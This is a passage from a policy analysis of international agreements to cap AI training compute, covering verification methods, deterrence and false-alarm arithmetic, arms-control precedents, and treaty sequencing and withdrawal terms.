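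Whether that is good enough depends on the ceiling on training compute. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible working speed, 10,000 of them would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which two of the proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten would ban training. The same chips would need about three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. That plan depends heavily on verification because the parties do not trust one another. Satellites can provide much of the verification for a high ceiling but much less for a low one. The ceiling may also have to fall as training methods improve.

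Chip records help with verification because few companies make the most advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces about 90 per cent of them, and only three companies supply the special memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch's survey of large data centres has located only 15 per cent of the chips, though a more thorough search would find more. The other members could also know that a company owns 50,000 chips without knowing what it uses them for.

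Site visits can answer simpler questions about use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that visits could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips at declared data centres and install cameras to check that they stayed there. To find out what the chips compute, inspectors would need a log of the work and would rerun a sample to see whether the results matched. If the log accounts for 95% of chip time, the remaining 5% has to be too little for a forbidden training run. But governments would first have to build a data centre for the reruns that both sides trust not to leak the model.

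Staff may know things that inspectors cannot see. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation and can help answer all four of Baker and colleagues' questions. Their success depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. These methods should therefore work better for large training projects than for small ones, and in countries where engineers can report concerns without being imprisoned.

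Technical attestations could provide the most detail. An attestation is a signed electronic record, produced by a chip or an attached device, of what the chip has run or where it is. Other devices could tap the cables between chips, or measure the chips' power use and compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. For now, they expect that a capable state could defeat the three technical layers.

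| Method | What it can show | What stays uncertain | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a government admits to | Whether the list is true and complete | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Large building projects and power supplies | What the computers inside are doing | Usable now by states that have it |
| Chip records | Who made and bought the chips | Where the chips are and what they run | Trade data now; a full registry soon |
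| Site visits | How many chips a declared site has | What they compute, unless inspectors can test the logs | Usable now with the host's consent |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any breach | Whether anyone who knows will speak | Usable now |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | What it is doing | Software versions soon; tamper-resistant ones need research |
| Network taps and sensors | Whether activity matches the declared work | Whether a capable state could defeat them | Need research |
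| Records made inside chips | What a chip has run | Whether a capable state could falsify them | Need research |

### Which methods are ready

Two studies of AI verification mostly consider different agreements, so their conclusions can seem to contradict each other. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements today. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research.

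| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited degree | To a limited degree |

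According to the Oxford assessment in the table, the six states could not yet reliably verify a compute ceiling, because it regulates computing in data centres. Scher and Thiergart examine three goals close to what a compute ceiling requires: locating chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that an evaluation tested the right model. The two studies therefore agree more about the compute ceiling than their summaries suggest.

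Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem hard by assuming that developers can spread training over several data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing power needed, and that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work that treaties may have to regulate. Their "yes" after five years therefore applies even under unfavourable conditions, provided that governments make the effort. Scher and Thiergart also assume that the cheats are well-resourced states, but they take strong political will for granted. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and their working paper had not gone through formal peer review.

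Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work differently, into three tasks for states. States have to track new chips, find existing capacity outside the system, and stop monitored sites from breaking the rules. They argue that finding the outside capacity is the first task to become impossible as the ceiling falls, yet the eight proposals they compare pay more attention to monitored sites. Their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, although such mutual checking is most of the problem for a small group of rivals.

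Estimates of the time needed also vary. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of monitoring device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop controls built into new chips, and another four years for those chips to become widespread. Answers from experts consulted for the UN brief ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "impossible". Devices that fit existing chips are the better choice for a group that needs verification soon. Even if work began in 2027, the group would probably have to rely on declarations, visits, records and people until near the end of the decade.

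All this concerns training, but the biological-risk agreement also depends on how states use their models afterwards. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling models in use. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement, although a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The ratings suggest that a government could show that it supervises its companies' public AI services long before it could prove what its own laboratories do.

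### How much detection is enough

Imperfect checks can still deter cheating. Let p be the chance that the other members detect a breach. If they do, they end cooperation with the cheat permanently, and if they do not, cooperation continues. The condition for keeping the agreement, which compares the immediate gain from cheating with the later cooperation a government stands to lose, becomes

g ≤ pvδ/(1−δ).

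This assumes one act of cheating and one chance of detection. Suppose δ is 0.9, so the governments care more about the future than in the earlier example. With g = 6 and v = 2, the compute limit alone requires 6 ≤ 18p, so p must be at least 0.33. Linking it to chip access brings the totals to g = 7 and v = 5. The requirement is then 7 ≤ 45p, so p must be at least 0.16.

| Weight on the next round (δ) | Detection needed for the compute limit alone | Detection needed if linked to chip access |
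|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Fails even if detection is certain | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Whether linked agreements hold depends as much on the governments' patience as on the quality of inspection. An intelligence service that catches one breach in five would be good enough if the governments are patient, but nearly useless if they are impatient.

The link may help slightly more than the table suggests. A buyer notices immediately when chips fail to arrive, so a government that cheated on both agreements would be detected. Its best option would be to exceed the ceiling but keep delivering chips. It would then gain 6 instead of 7 while still risking both agreements, and a p of about 0.13 would be enough to deter it. The thresholds also hold for a government that plans to cheat repeatedly, if each round brings the same gain and the same independent chance of detection.

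Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. If three methods each have a 15 per cent chance of catching a breach, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent. That is enough for the compute limit at δ = 0.9, whereas two methods would give only 28 per cent. But if all three depend on the same company's records, one false record could mislead them all, which is why the independence of Baker and colleagues' layers matters.

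The formula is least reliable if a single breach could be decisive. Suppose a secret training run gave a government such a lead that it no longer needed the other members' chips or restraint. Losing their cooperation would then hardly matter to it, so v would be a poor measure of the penalty. Members would also have to detect the breach before the model was finished. A yearly inspection could find perfect evidence of a three-month training run and still be too late, so p should include only breaches that members would discover in time to act.

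### Inspections and military secrets

Governments that want a higher p can usually get it by opening their data centres to inspectors, but the inspectors might also learn things the governments want to keep secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control.

In this model, one state may arm in secret and another may respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. The first state can either stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on intelligence, or admit inspectors. An agreement requires enough openness for monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the rival would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement. If the minimum openness needed to deter cheating is above the maximum the first state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both states would prefer one to an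 arms race.

The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. Mistrust alone does not rule out arms control, because a state can overcome it by allowing its rival to inspect. Agreements fail when inspections would also reveal information that endangers the inspected state.

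Three periods of history provide the evidence:

- Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow its government. The inspections never reassured other states, which contributed to the war in 2003.
- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did manage to limit the construction of large warships, which they could verify through espionage.
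- During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed inspections, once both sides thought them less dangerous.

According to Coe and Vaynman, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The three cases are therefore important, but the trade-off need not explain all of that arming. Other things changed too, particularly in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union had a new leader with different aims. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make rivals more willing to limit arms. States that had relied on informal understandings then choose lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk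 on intensive verification.

The trade-off is mild at some AI sites and severe at others. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at sites that belong to civilian firms in a country with a free press, because those sites hold few other secrets. A commercial data centre that trains chatbots comes close to this. But if an intelligence agency rents part of the building, an inspector who examines the network may learn something about the agency's work. Governments also want to keep the civilian benefits of the technology they are limiting, so they cannot simply close every site that is hard to inspect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this dilemma for almost all technology with military uses.

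Linking agreements can help because it reduces how much inspection the group needs. Suppose visits to declared data centres would give a detection chance of 0.25, and anything more intrusive would expose military work. The six states could not safely inspect enough for the compute limit alone, which requires a detection chance of 0.33, but the visits would be enough for the linked agreements, which require only 0.16.

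Governments can also change what inspectors have to see by putting military computing in separate buildings and keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites. They could also jointly build a trusted data centre of the kind described by Harack and colleagues and in the UN brief. A developer would bring its model, an evaluator would bring secret test questions, and both would inspect the program that combined them. Each side would see only the final score. According to the UN brief, today's chips are probably not secure enough to protect such secrets from every state.

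### The cost of false alarms

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors can miss a breach but never report one that did not happen, whereas real instruments make both mistakes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers based on power use and other signals can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperate. It found no published study that measures how often detection from power use alone gives a false alarm, which is a serious gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. If a test wrongly flagged 2 per cent of 1,000 innocent sites, governments would have twenty false alarms to investigate.

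The chance of a false accusation also rises with the number of treaty members. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of being falsely accused in a round, and the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent, for three members and 33 per cent for twenty. For the six compute states, it is 11 per cent in one round and 70 per cent over ten rounds.

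False alarms also weaken deterrence. Let f be the false-alarm rate for each member and n the number of members. If any accusation ends cooperation for everyone, the condition becomes

g ≤ (p − f)vδ(1−f)ⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − δ(1−f)ⁿ).

False alarms may end cooperation even when a member obeys the rules, so only the difference between the chance of detecting cheating (p) and the chance of a false alarm (f) deters cheating. False alarms also make cooperation likely to end eventually, so a member has less future cooperation to lose by cheating. With f at 2 per cent and a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the required chance of detection rises sharply.

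| Members | Chance of a false alarm each round | Detection needed for the compute limit alone | Detection needed if linked to chip access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, with no false alarms | 0% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 11% | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 33% | Fails even if detection is certain | 0.93 |

A small group will have fewer false alarms than a large one that uses the same instruments, but it also has fewer neutral members to judge an accusation. If one of three states accuses another, only the third is left to decide, and it may depend on one of the other two for chips.

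The best protection is to treat an alarm as a reason to inspect. Suppose a remote check catches 40 per cent of real breaches and wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent members. An inspection then confirms 90 per cent of the real breaches flagged and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the false alarms. Together, the two steps catch 36 per cent of breaches and wrongly find 0.04 per cent of innocent members in breach. For six states, that is just good enough for the compute limit on its own.

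This procedure works only if members admit the inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can presume a breach if a state refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear verification, and that a treaty can make refusal a breach in itself. The group can then see a refusal even when it can't see the underlying conduct. But a refusal can be a false alarm, as Iraq's obstruction was. A compute agreement should therefore let a member that refuses entry to a room offer other evidence, such as measurements of the power going into it, before the group presumes a breach.

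### Nuclear inspectors in Brazil and Argentina, and none for biological weapons

In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency to check that their nuclear programmes were peaceful. Inspectors from each country visit the other's facilities, and the agency's governing commission has two members from each country. Under a further agreement, in force since 1994, the IAEA also inspects both countries. It takes the joint agency's work into account but must make independent measurements and reach its own conclusions.

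The arrangement has survived at least one serious dispute over secrecy. In 2004 Brazil would not let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, because it wanted to protect their design. Under a compromise, Brazil kept the centrifuges largely out of view but gave inspectors better access to the surrounding pipes and valves, so they could still account for the uranium. The equivalent for AI would be to let inspectors measure the power and data that enter a group of chips without seeing the model.

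The Biological Weapons Convention has more than 180 parties but no inspectorate, and its support unit in Geneva has a handful of staff and no power to investigate. A state that suspects a breach can call a meeting of the parties or complain to the UN Security Council. In 1997 Cuba called a meeting to accuse the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, but the parties could not decide whether the accusation was true. After Russia made accusations in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, another meeting ended without agreement. The Security Council then rejected Russia's request for an inquiry, with only Russia and China voting for it. Most governments thought the accusations baseless, but the convention had no inspectors to settle the matter.

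Group size alone does not determine whether an agreement can be verified. In 1992, after Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, Britain, Russia and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological facilities. They made some visits to civilian sites but never settled the terms for military ones, and the process faded out in the mid-1990s. Even with only three members, the group faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

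The subject matter probably explains more than the number of members does. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the total with the records, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines. Brazil and Argentina also had an easier political task, because both had returned to civilian rule and their presidents had visited each other's sensitive nuclear sites in the 1980s, before the agency existed. The agency confirmed an improvement in relations that had already begun, so its record is weak evidence about what inspectors could achieve between the United States and China.

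The joint agency is a good precedent for counting AI chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. Verifying software safeguards against biological misuse is closer to the problem of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. A developer can change the safeguards in minutes, so an inspector's findings may not apply to the version that users have the next day.

### When a framework should accept the group's findings

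Suppose the six compute states tell the framework's conference that all of them stayed below the ceiling. The other seventy-six parties have not seen the evidence, and they have reason to doubt the claim because the six governments check only one another and might all prefer to overlook small breaches. If the group instead accuses one of its members, outsiders may wonder whether the accusers want to weaken a rival. A finding is more convincing when it goes against the interests of the states that make it, for example when a close ally of the accused confirms the breach.

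The framework could copy the division of labour between the IAEA and the Brazilian-Argentine agency, using the group's findings but keeping the right to make some measurements of its own. If the group inspects forty data centres a year, the framework's inspectors might recheck eight, chosen at random after the group has reported. Each false report would have a 20 per cent chance of being rechecked. If four of the forty reports were false, the chance of rechecking at least one would be about 61 per cent. This would cost a fifth as much as inspecting every site again.

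Acceptance should also depend on what would follow from it. If the conference only wants to publish a yearly summary, it can print the group's findings and say whose they are. Before it recommended penalties, it should require more:

- a description of the method, including how often it misses breaches and how often it gives false alarms;
- any dissenting opinion from a member of the group or one of its inspectors;
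- a reply from the accused state;
- at least one piece of evidence that people outside the group have examined themselves.

Secret intelligence will often fail the last requirement. Baker and colleagues note that it is hard for third parties to verify, because a government that reveals how it knows something may lose its source. In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the Security Council, and much of it proved wrong. The framework could still use secret information to choose which sites its inspectors visit. It would then base its conclusion on what they found, so the government that supplied the tip would not have to expose its source.

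Without anyone's help, outsiders can buy satellite images of large data centres, compare customs records with declared chip imports and test the models that companies release. These methods would show whether the group had left a very large site off its list, or whether a member was importing far more chips than it declared. They would not show what a training run involved or how much computing power it used. For that, the framework needs access to a data centre or to a trusted place where part of the work can be rerun.

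Two of the six compute states have not joined the framework, so its inspectors have no right to enter their data centres. The conference could accept the group's findings about the other four on the terms above. For the two states outside the framework, it could report only what the group had said and what public evidence supported, unless they accepted the same random rechecks as part of the compute agreement.

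## The order of building and the effects of exit

The order in which governments conclude agreements affects what they can later ask of one another. If all six compute states had been required to join the framework first, its inspectors might now have access to all their data centres. The terms on which a government may leave affect how far the others can rely on it.

### Three sequences

Governments can begin with the framework, as they did for ozone and climate. They can begin with a small-group agreement and attach it to a framework later. Or they can negotiate both at once and write the connection into each text before either is in force.

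| Sequence | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Framework first | All states help to set the aims and definitions | Training continues without limits while the protocol is under negotiation |
| Small group first | Limits start as soon as a few governments agree | Outsiders face rules they did not write and may start a rival agreement |
| Both at once | The texts can share definitions and inspectors from the start | If one text fails, the other has a gap |

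The United States and the Soviet Union tried the third sequence with chemical weapons. In June 1990 they agreed to destroy most of their stocks and inspect each other, while a larger group of states was still negotiating a worldwide ban in Geneva. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, allowed its inspectorate to only supplement the two countries' own checks. But the bilateral agreement never entered into force, so the inspectorate had to carry out all the inspections in both countries. If an AI framework will rely on a small group's inspections, it should also have the legal power and the money to carry them out itself.

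### Starting with the committed states

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) observe that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers hope to include eventually. They argue that this can be rational, because an agreement that starts with committed states and admits others later can reach deeper cooperation than one that includes everyone from the beginning.

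Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their model using eleven states that disagree about how much pollution to allow. The same reasoning applies to limits on the size of AI training runs. Suppose the strictest state prefers a limit of 1 unit, the next 2, and so on up to 11. Every member must accept the same limit, and under majority rule that limit is the one the middle member prefers. The limit is 6 if all eleven states join at the start, but 3 if the five strictest start alone.

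Whether the limit stays at 3 depends on the voting rule. If the other six states join later and a simple majority can change the limit, it goes back up to 6. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume a two-thirds majority, or eight votes out of eleven. Exactly eight states (4 to 11) want a limit above 3, so all eight must agree to raise it, and state 4 can hold out for a limit of 4. Starting small then produces a stricter limit for all eleven.

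A strict limit on a few states can still achieve less than a looser one on many. If each state would otherwise train at the size it prefers, a limit of 3 on the five founders removes only 3 units, from states 4 and 5, while a limit of 6 on all eleven states removes 15. But the figure of 15 assumes that the five states that lose the vote stay in, and Gilligan points out that a government can refuse to sign.

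Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off between breadth and depth comes from requiring every member to accept the same level of commitment. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols set different levels for different countries. If members can negotiate separate levels, a reluctant state can join on easier terms without weakening other members' commitments, and in Gilligan's model a broader agreement can even be deeper. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) started with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the world's market economies at the time, and its early members included some very protectionist states.

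The later history of the trade system fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument better. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from their size and distance. It finds that the GATT and the WTO had their strongest effects when they had the fewest members, and these effects eventually became statistically insignificant as more countries joined. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because countries that joined late may have differed from the founders in other ways.

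Whether an AI agreement should start with few members or many probably depends on the duty it imposes. A ceiling on training runs needs to be the same for everyone, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when it is trained in a smaller country. It therefore suits an agreement that starts with few members. Funding, reporting deadlines and help with testing can vary between members, so there is little reason to exclude reluctant states from agreements on those subjects.

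### Rules that newcomers inherit

A voting rule that protects a strict limit also protects everything else the founders wrote, including terms that merely suit them. In 1970, the European Community's six members agreed on equal access to one another's fishing waters as Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Norway were opening talks to join. The applicants had much richer waters than the six. They won a ten-year exemption for some coastal areas, but Norwegian voters rejected membership in 1972, partly because of fishing.

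The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a more lasting division. It recognises only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so no other state can qualify later. A compute agreement would create a similar division if it let its founders keep their most powerful models but forbade newcomers to build equivalents.

The Tribune worries that the US-China dialogue on AI could turn into an attempt to set rules for everyone else. It also thinks the two countries' competition for markets may limit collusion and give countries such as India some leverage. The founders could let other governments comment on drafts, and could promise a review conference where newcomers can reopen any term except the ceiling. But newcomers would gain little from the conference if every change needed the founders' consent.

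### Attaching a US-China agreement to a wider convention

Suppose the United States and China conclude a compute agreement in 2028 that bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and lets each country inspect the other's large data centres. In 2031 eighty other states bring a framework convention into force. The two countries want to join the convention and turn their agreement into a protocol open to other states.

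They should keep the old agreement in force until the protocol binds them both, because otherwise months could pass without any ceiling. The GATT similarly remained in force for a year after the WTO began work in 1995.

The WTO negotiates terms of accession with each applicant, and China, which joined in 2001 after fifteen years of talks, had to accept some duties that older members did not have. In the AI convention, the applicants would have the stronger bargaining position, since the convention would need the two powers more than they needed it. Each would probably demand a veto over changes to the ceiling. The other parties could accept that if reporting rules and the admission of new members were decided by ordinary vote, so that neither power could keep a rival out of the protocol.

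The drafters could borrow three conditions from the Chemical Weapons Convention for accepting inspections that have already taken place. The inspectorate could rely on the bilateral checks if their rules were consistent with the convention's, if they gave enough assurance of compliance, and if the two countries kept the inspectorate fully informed. Counts of chips that cameras had watched continuously since 2028 could then serve as the opening inventory. Claims about what the chips had computed would be harder to accept, because new inspectors could check them only if somebody had kept the logs and the data needed to rerun the work. The two governments would have to start keeping those records in 2028, years before anyone else could ask for them.

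Newcomers may need exceptions at first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a third country whose largest run was a tenth of the ceiling in 2028 would be training at more than six times the ceiling by 2031. The protocol could let that country keep its existing model if it declared and tested the model and trained it no further. The exemption should cover only runs that began before the accession talks opened, since a future cut-off date would encourage developers to rush to start runs before it. The ceiling should apply to new runs from the day the country joins, but the country could have 90 days to declare its data centres and a year to pass the laws that inspectors need.

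The definitions may not match either. If the 2028 agreement counts only the main training run, a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of main training and 4 × 10²⁵ of later fine-tuning is legal. If the convention counts both, the model's total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is over the ceiling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists fine-tuning among the ways to get around a threshold, along with distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and splitting a run across reporting boundaries. The wider definition is therefore better, and it could apply to runs that begin after an agreed date. The United States and China should make this change before they attach their agreement, when only the two of them have to consent, because a protocol with thirty members might need the consent of all thirty.

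### Leaving the parent treaty

The Vienna ozone convention lets a party withdraw after four years of membership, on one year's notice. Under Article 19, a state that leaves the convention also leaves all its protocols. The climate convention has the same rule, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* explains, but it lets a state give notice after three years. The rule works in only one direction, so a state can leave the Montreal Protocol and stay in the ozone convention. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which surveys exit terms, found that no state had left either ozone treaty.

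The rule makes practical sense because a protocol relies on its parent's institutions and procedures. The rule also gives states another reason to stay in the parent. But if a government leaves anyway, perhaps over a human rights duty, its protocol commitments end too. If one of the six compute states did this under a closed protocol, the other five would lose its promise to respect the ceiling over an unrelated dispute. Drafters could instead keep a departing state bound by the compute protocol until it gave separate notice, and let it keep its vote there.

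### The US withdrawal from the climate convention

In late November 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the climate convention. It gave notice of its withdrawal from Paris on 27 January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025). It gave notice of its withdrawal from the convention on 27 February 2026, effective 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) still described the second exit as pending on 17 November.

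When the United States leaves the UN climate convention, the clause that also ends a country's membership of protocols will have no effect, because the United States has already left Paris and never joined Kyoto. To return to Paris, it will first have to rejoin the convention, since Just Security, a law website, points out that only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement. Rejoining the convention takes 90 days after the government deposits its papers, and rejoining Paris takes 30, so a future administration that did one after the other would need about four months. The first Trump administration left Paris but stayed in the convention, so President Biden was able to bring the country back into Paris in 30 days.

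The government could probably cancel its notice before 27 February, because the law of treaties generally allows this until a withdrawal takes effect, but that looks unlikely. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that American lawmakers and governors at this month's climate conference in Turkey promised a return to the Paris Agreement. But they cannot rejoin on the country's behalf, and the administration sent no official delegation for the second year running.

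US courts have not settled whether a president alone may leave a treaty that the Senate approved. When members of Congress challenged the US exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, a federal court dismissed the case in 2002 without deciding the question. Lawfare notes that the Senate approved the climate convention, whereas presidents have joined and left the Paris Agreement on their own authority. Just Security's contributors think the Senate's original approval of the convention remains in effect, which would help a future president to rejoin without another vote. Resources' *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action* warns that lawsuits over exit or return could leave the country's status unclear beyond the current presidential term.

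An AI framework should be ready for a large member to leave and come back when its government changes. A state that applies to rejoin a training ceiling should be able to accept it provisionally that same day, instead of remaining free to exceed it for another 90 days.

### Leaving an independent treaty

If the compute agreement is an independent treaty, a state that leaves the framework is still bound by the compute ceiling. A state that leaves only the compute agreement must still report to the framework, and other governments can keep using the framework's meetings to press it to return.

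Keeping treaties legally separate does not stop governments from linking them politically. The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads that had not yet entered into force. Russia's parliament had tied its approval of START II to the ABM Treaty. But START I and the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived. The damage could have been much greater if a single treaty with one exit clause had covered all these commitments.

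A departing state also remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. If one of the six compute states exceeded the ceiling in March and left in July, the others could still demand a remedy. To make that possible, the treaty should require the state to keep its records and answer inspectors' questions about its time as a member.

### Finke's plan for ending a limit

Exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early. Finke also asks when all the members should relax a limit on AI because the limit has served its purpose. None of the eight treaties or treaty pairs in the survey sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has succeeded.

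The study makes several assumptions:

- The agreement limits the computing power used for training, as in the plan by Scher and colleagues.
- The members of NATO and China sign it, while some states outside have a smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI.
- The United States leads China by about seven months.
- Members cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

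Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit first by whether they track the real risk, then by how much freedom they leave governments, how easily members can verify them, and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify but tracks the risk badly, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. If relaxing the limit required a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness tracks the risk best, but experts disagree on how much is enough.

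Finke therefore recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This reverses the order of the ozone treaties, because the restrictions come first and the members then work out when to lift them.

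The agreement seems to lapse at the end of the fifth year if members cannot agree on either the conditions or an extension, so a government that wants to escape the limit only has to refuse both. A rule that the limit continues for two years unless most members vote to end it would remove that advantage, although some governments might then refuse to join.

### Whether four months' notice would suit linked agreements

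A member could also leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke imagines that an outside state obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest completed project of this kind took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the data centre was finished. Without a capable outsider, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause. Four months is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study Finke cites.

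This reasoning starts from the needs of the state that wants to leave. The remaining states have a different problem, because a departing member already has its data centres and can begin training the day its notice expires. Suppose State A gives notice on 1 March and is free of the ceiling on 1 July. If State B gives notice on 15 April, it must respect the ceiling until 15 August, so State A has 45 days to train without competition from B. With 10,000 H100 chips, State A could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, more than fifteen times the limit in the plan by Scher and colleagues. The agreement could avoid this by allowing any member that gives notice within three months of the first to leave on the same date.

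If the ceiling is linked to chip supplies, a single notice period would also create problems for trade. Four months would give a buyer time to stockpile chips before leaving, but it would not give a customer that lost its supplier time to replace it, since new chip factories take years to build. Different duties therefore need different notice periods, and the ones below are illustrative.

| Duty | When it should end after a notice of withdrawal | Reason |
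|---|---|---|
| Respecting the training ceiling | After 4 months, with a common date for members that follow | Members may need to respond to an outsider |
| Selling chips to the departing state | New deliveries can stop immediately | The state could otherwise stockpile them |
| Selling chips to the remaining members | After 12 months | Buyers need time to find other suppliers |
| Admitting inspectors | When the ceiling ends, after an extra visit within 30 days of the notice | The others need to know what the state can do when it leaves |
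| Reporting serious incidents | After 12 months, or when the state leaves the framework if that is later | AI agents can still break into other countries' systems |

Stopping chip deliveries as soon as a state gives notice of withdrawal makes the right to leave less valuable. A government with a genuine emergency might then cheat in secret instead of giving notice. An independent panel could let deliveries for hospitals and other essential services continue, which would reduce that temptation without helping the state stockpile chips for training.

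The notice period should also restart in full if a government cancels its notice and later decides to leave after all. In March 1993, North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it expired. In January 2003, it claimed that it could leave almost immediately because only one day of the old notice remained. Many governments did not accept this, but the treaty had no rule on suspended notices. Under a compute agreement, the same manoeuvre would reduce four months of warning to one day.
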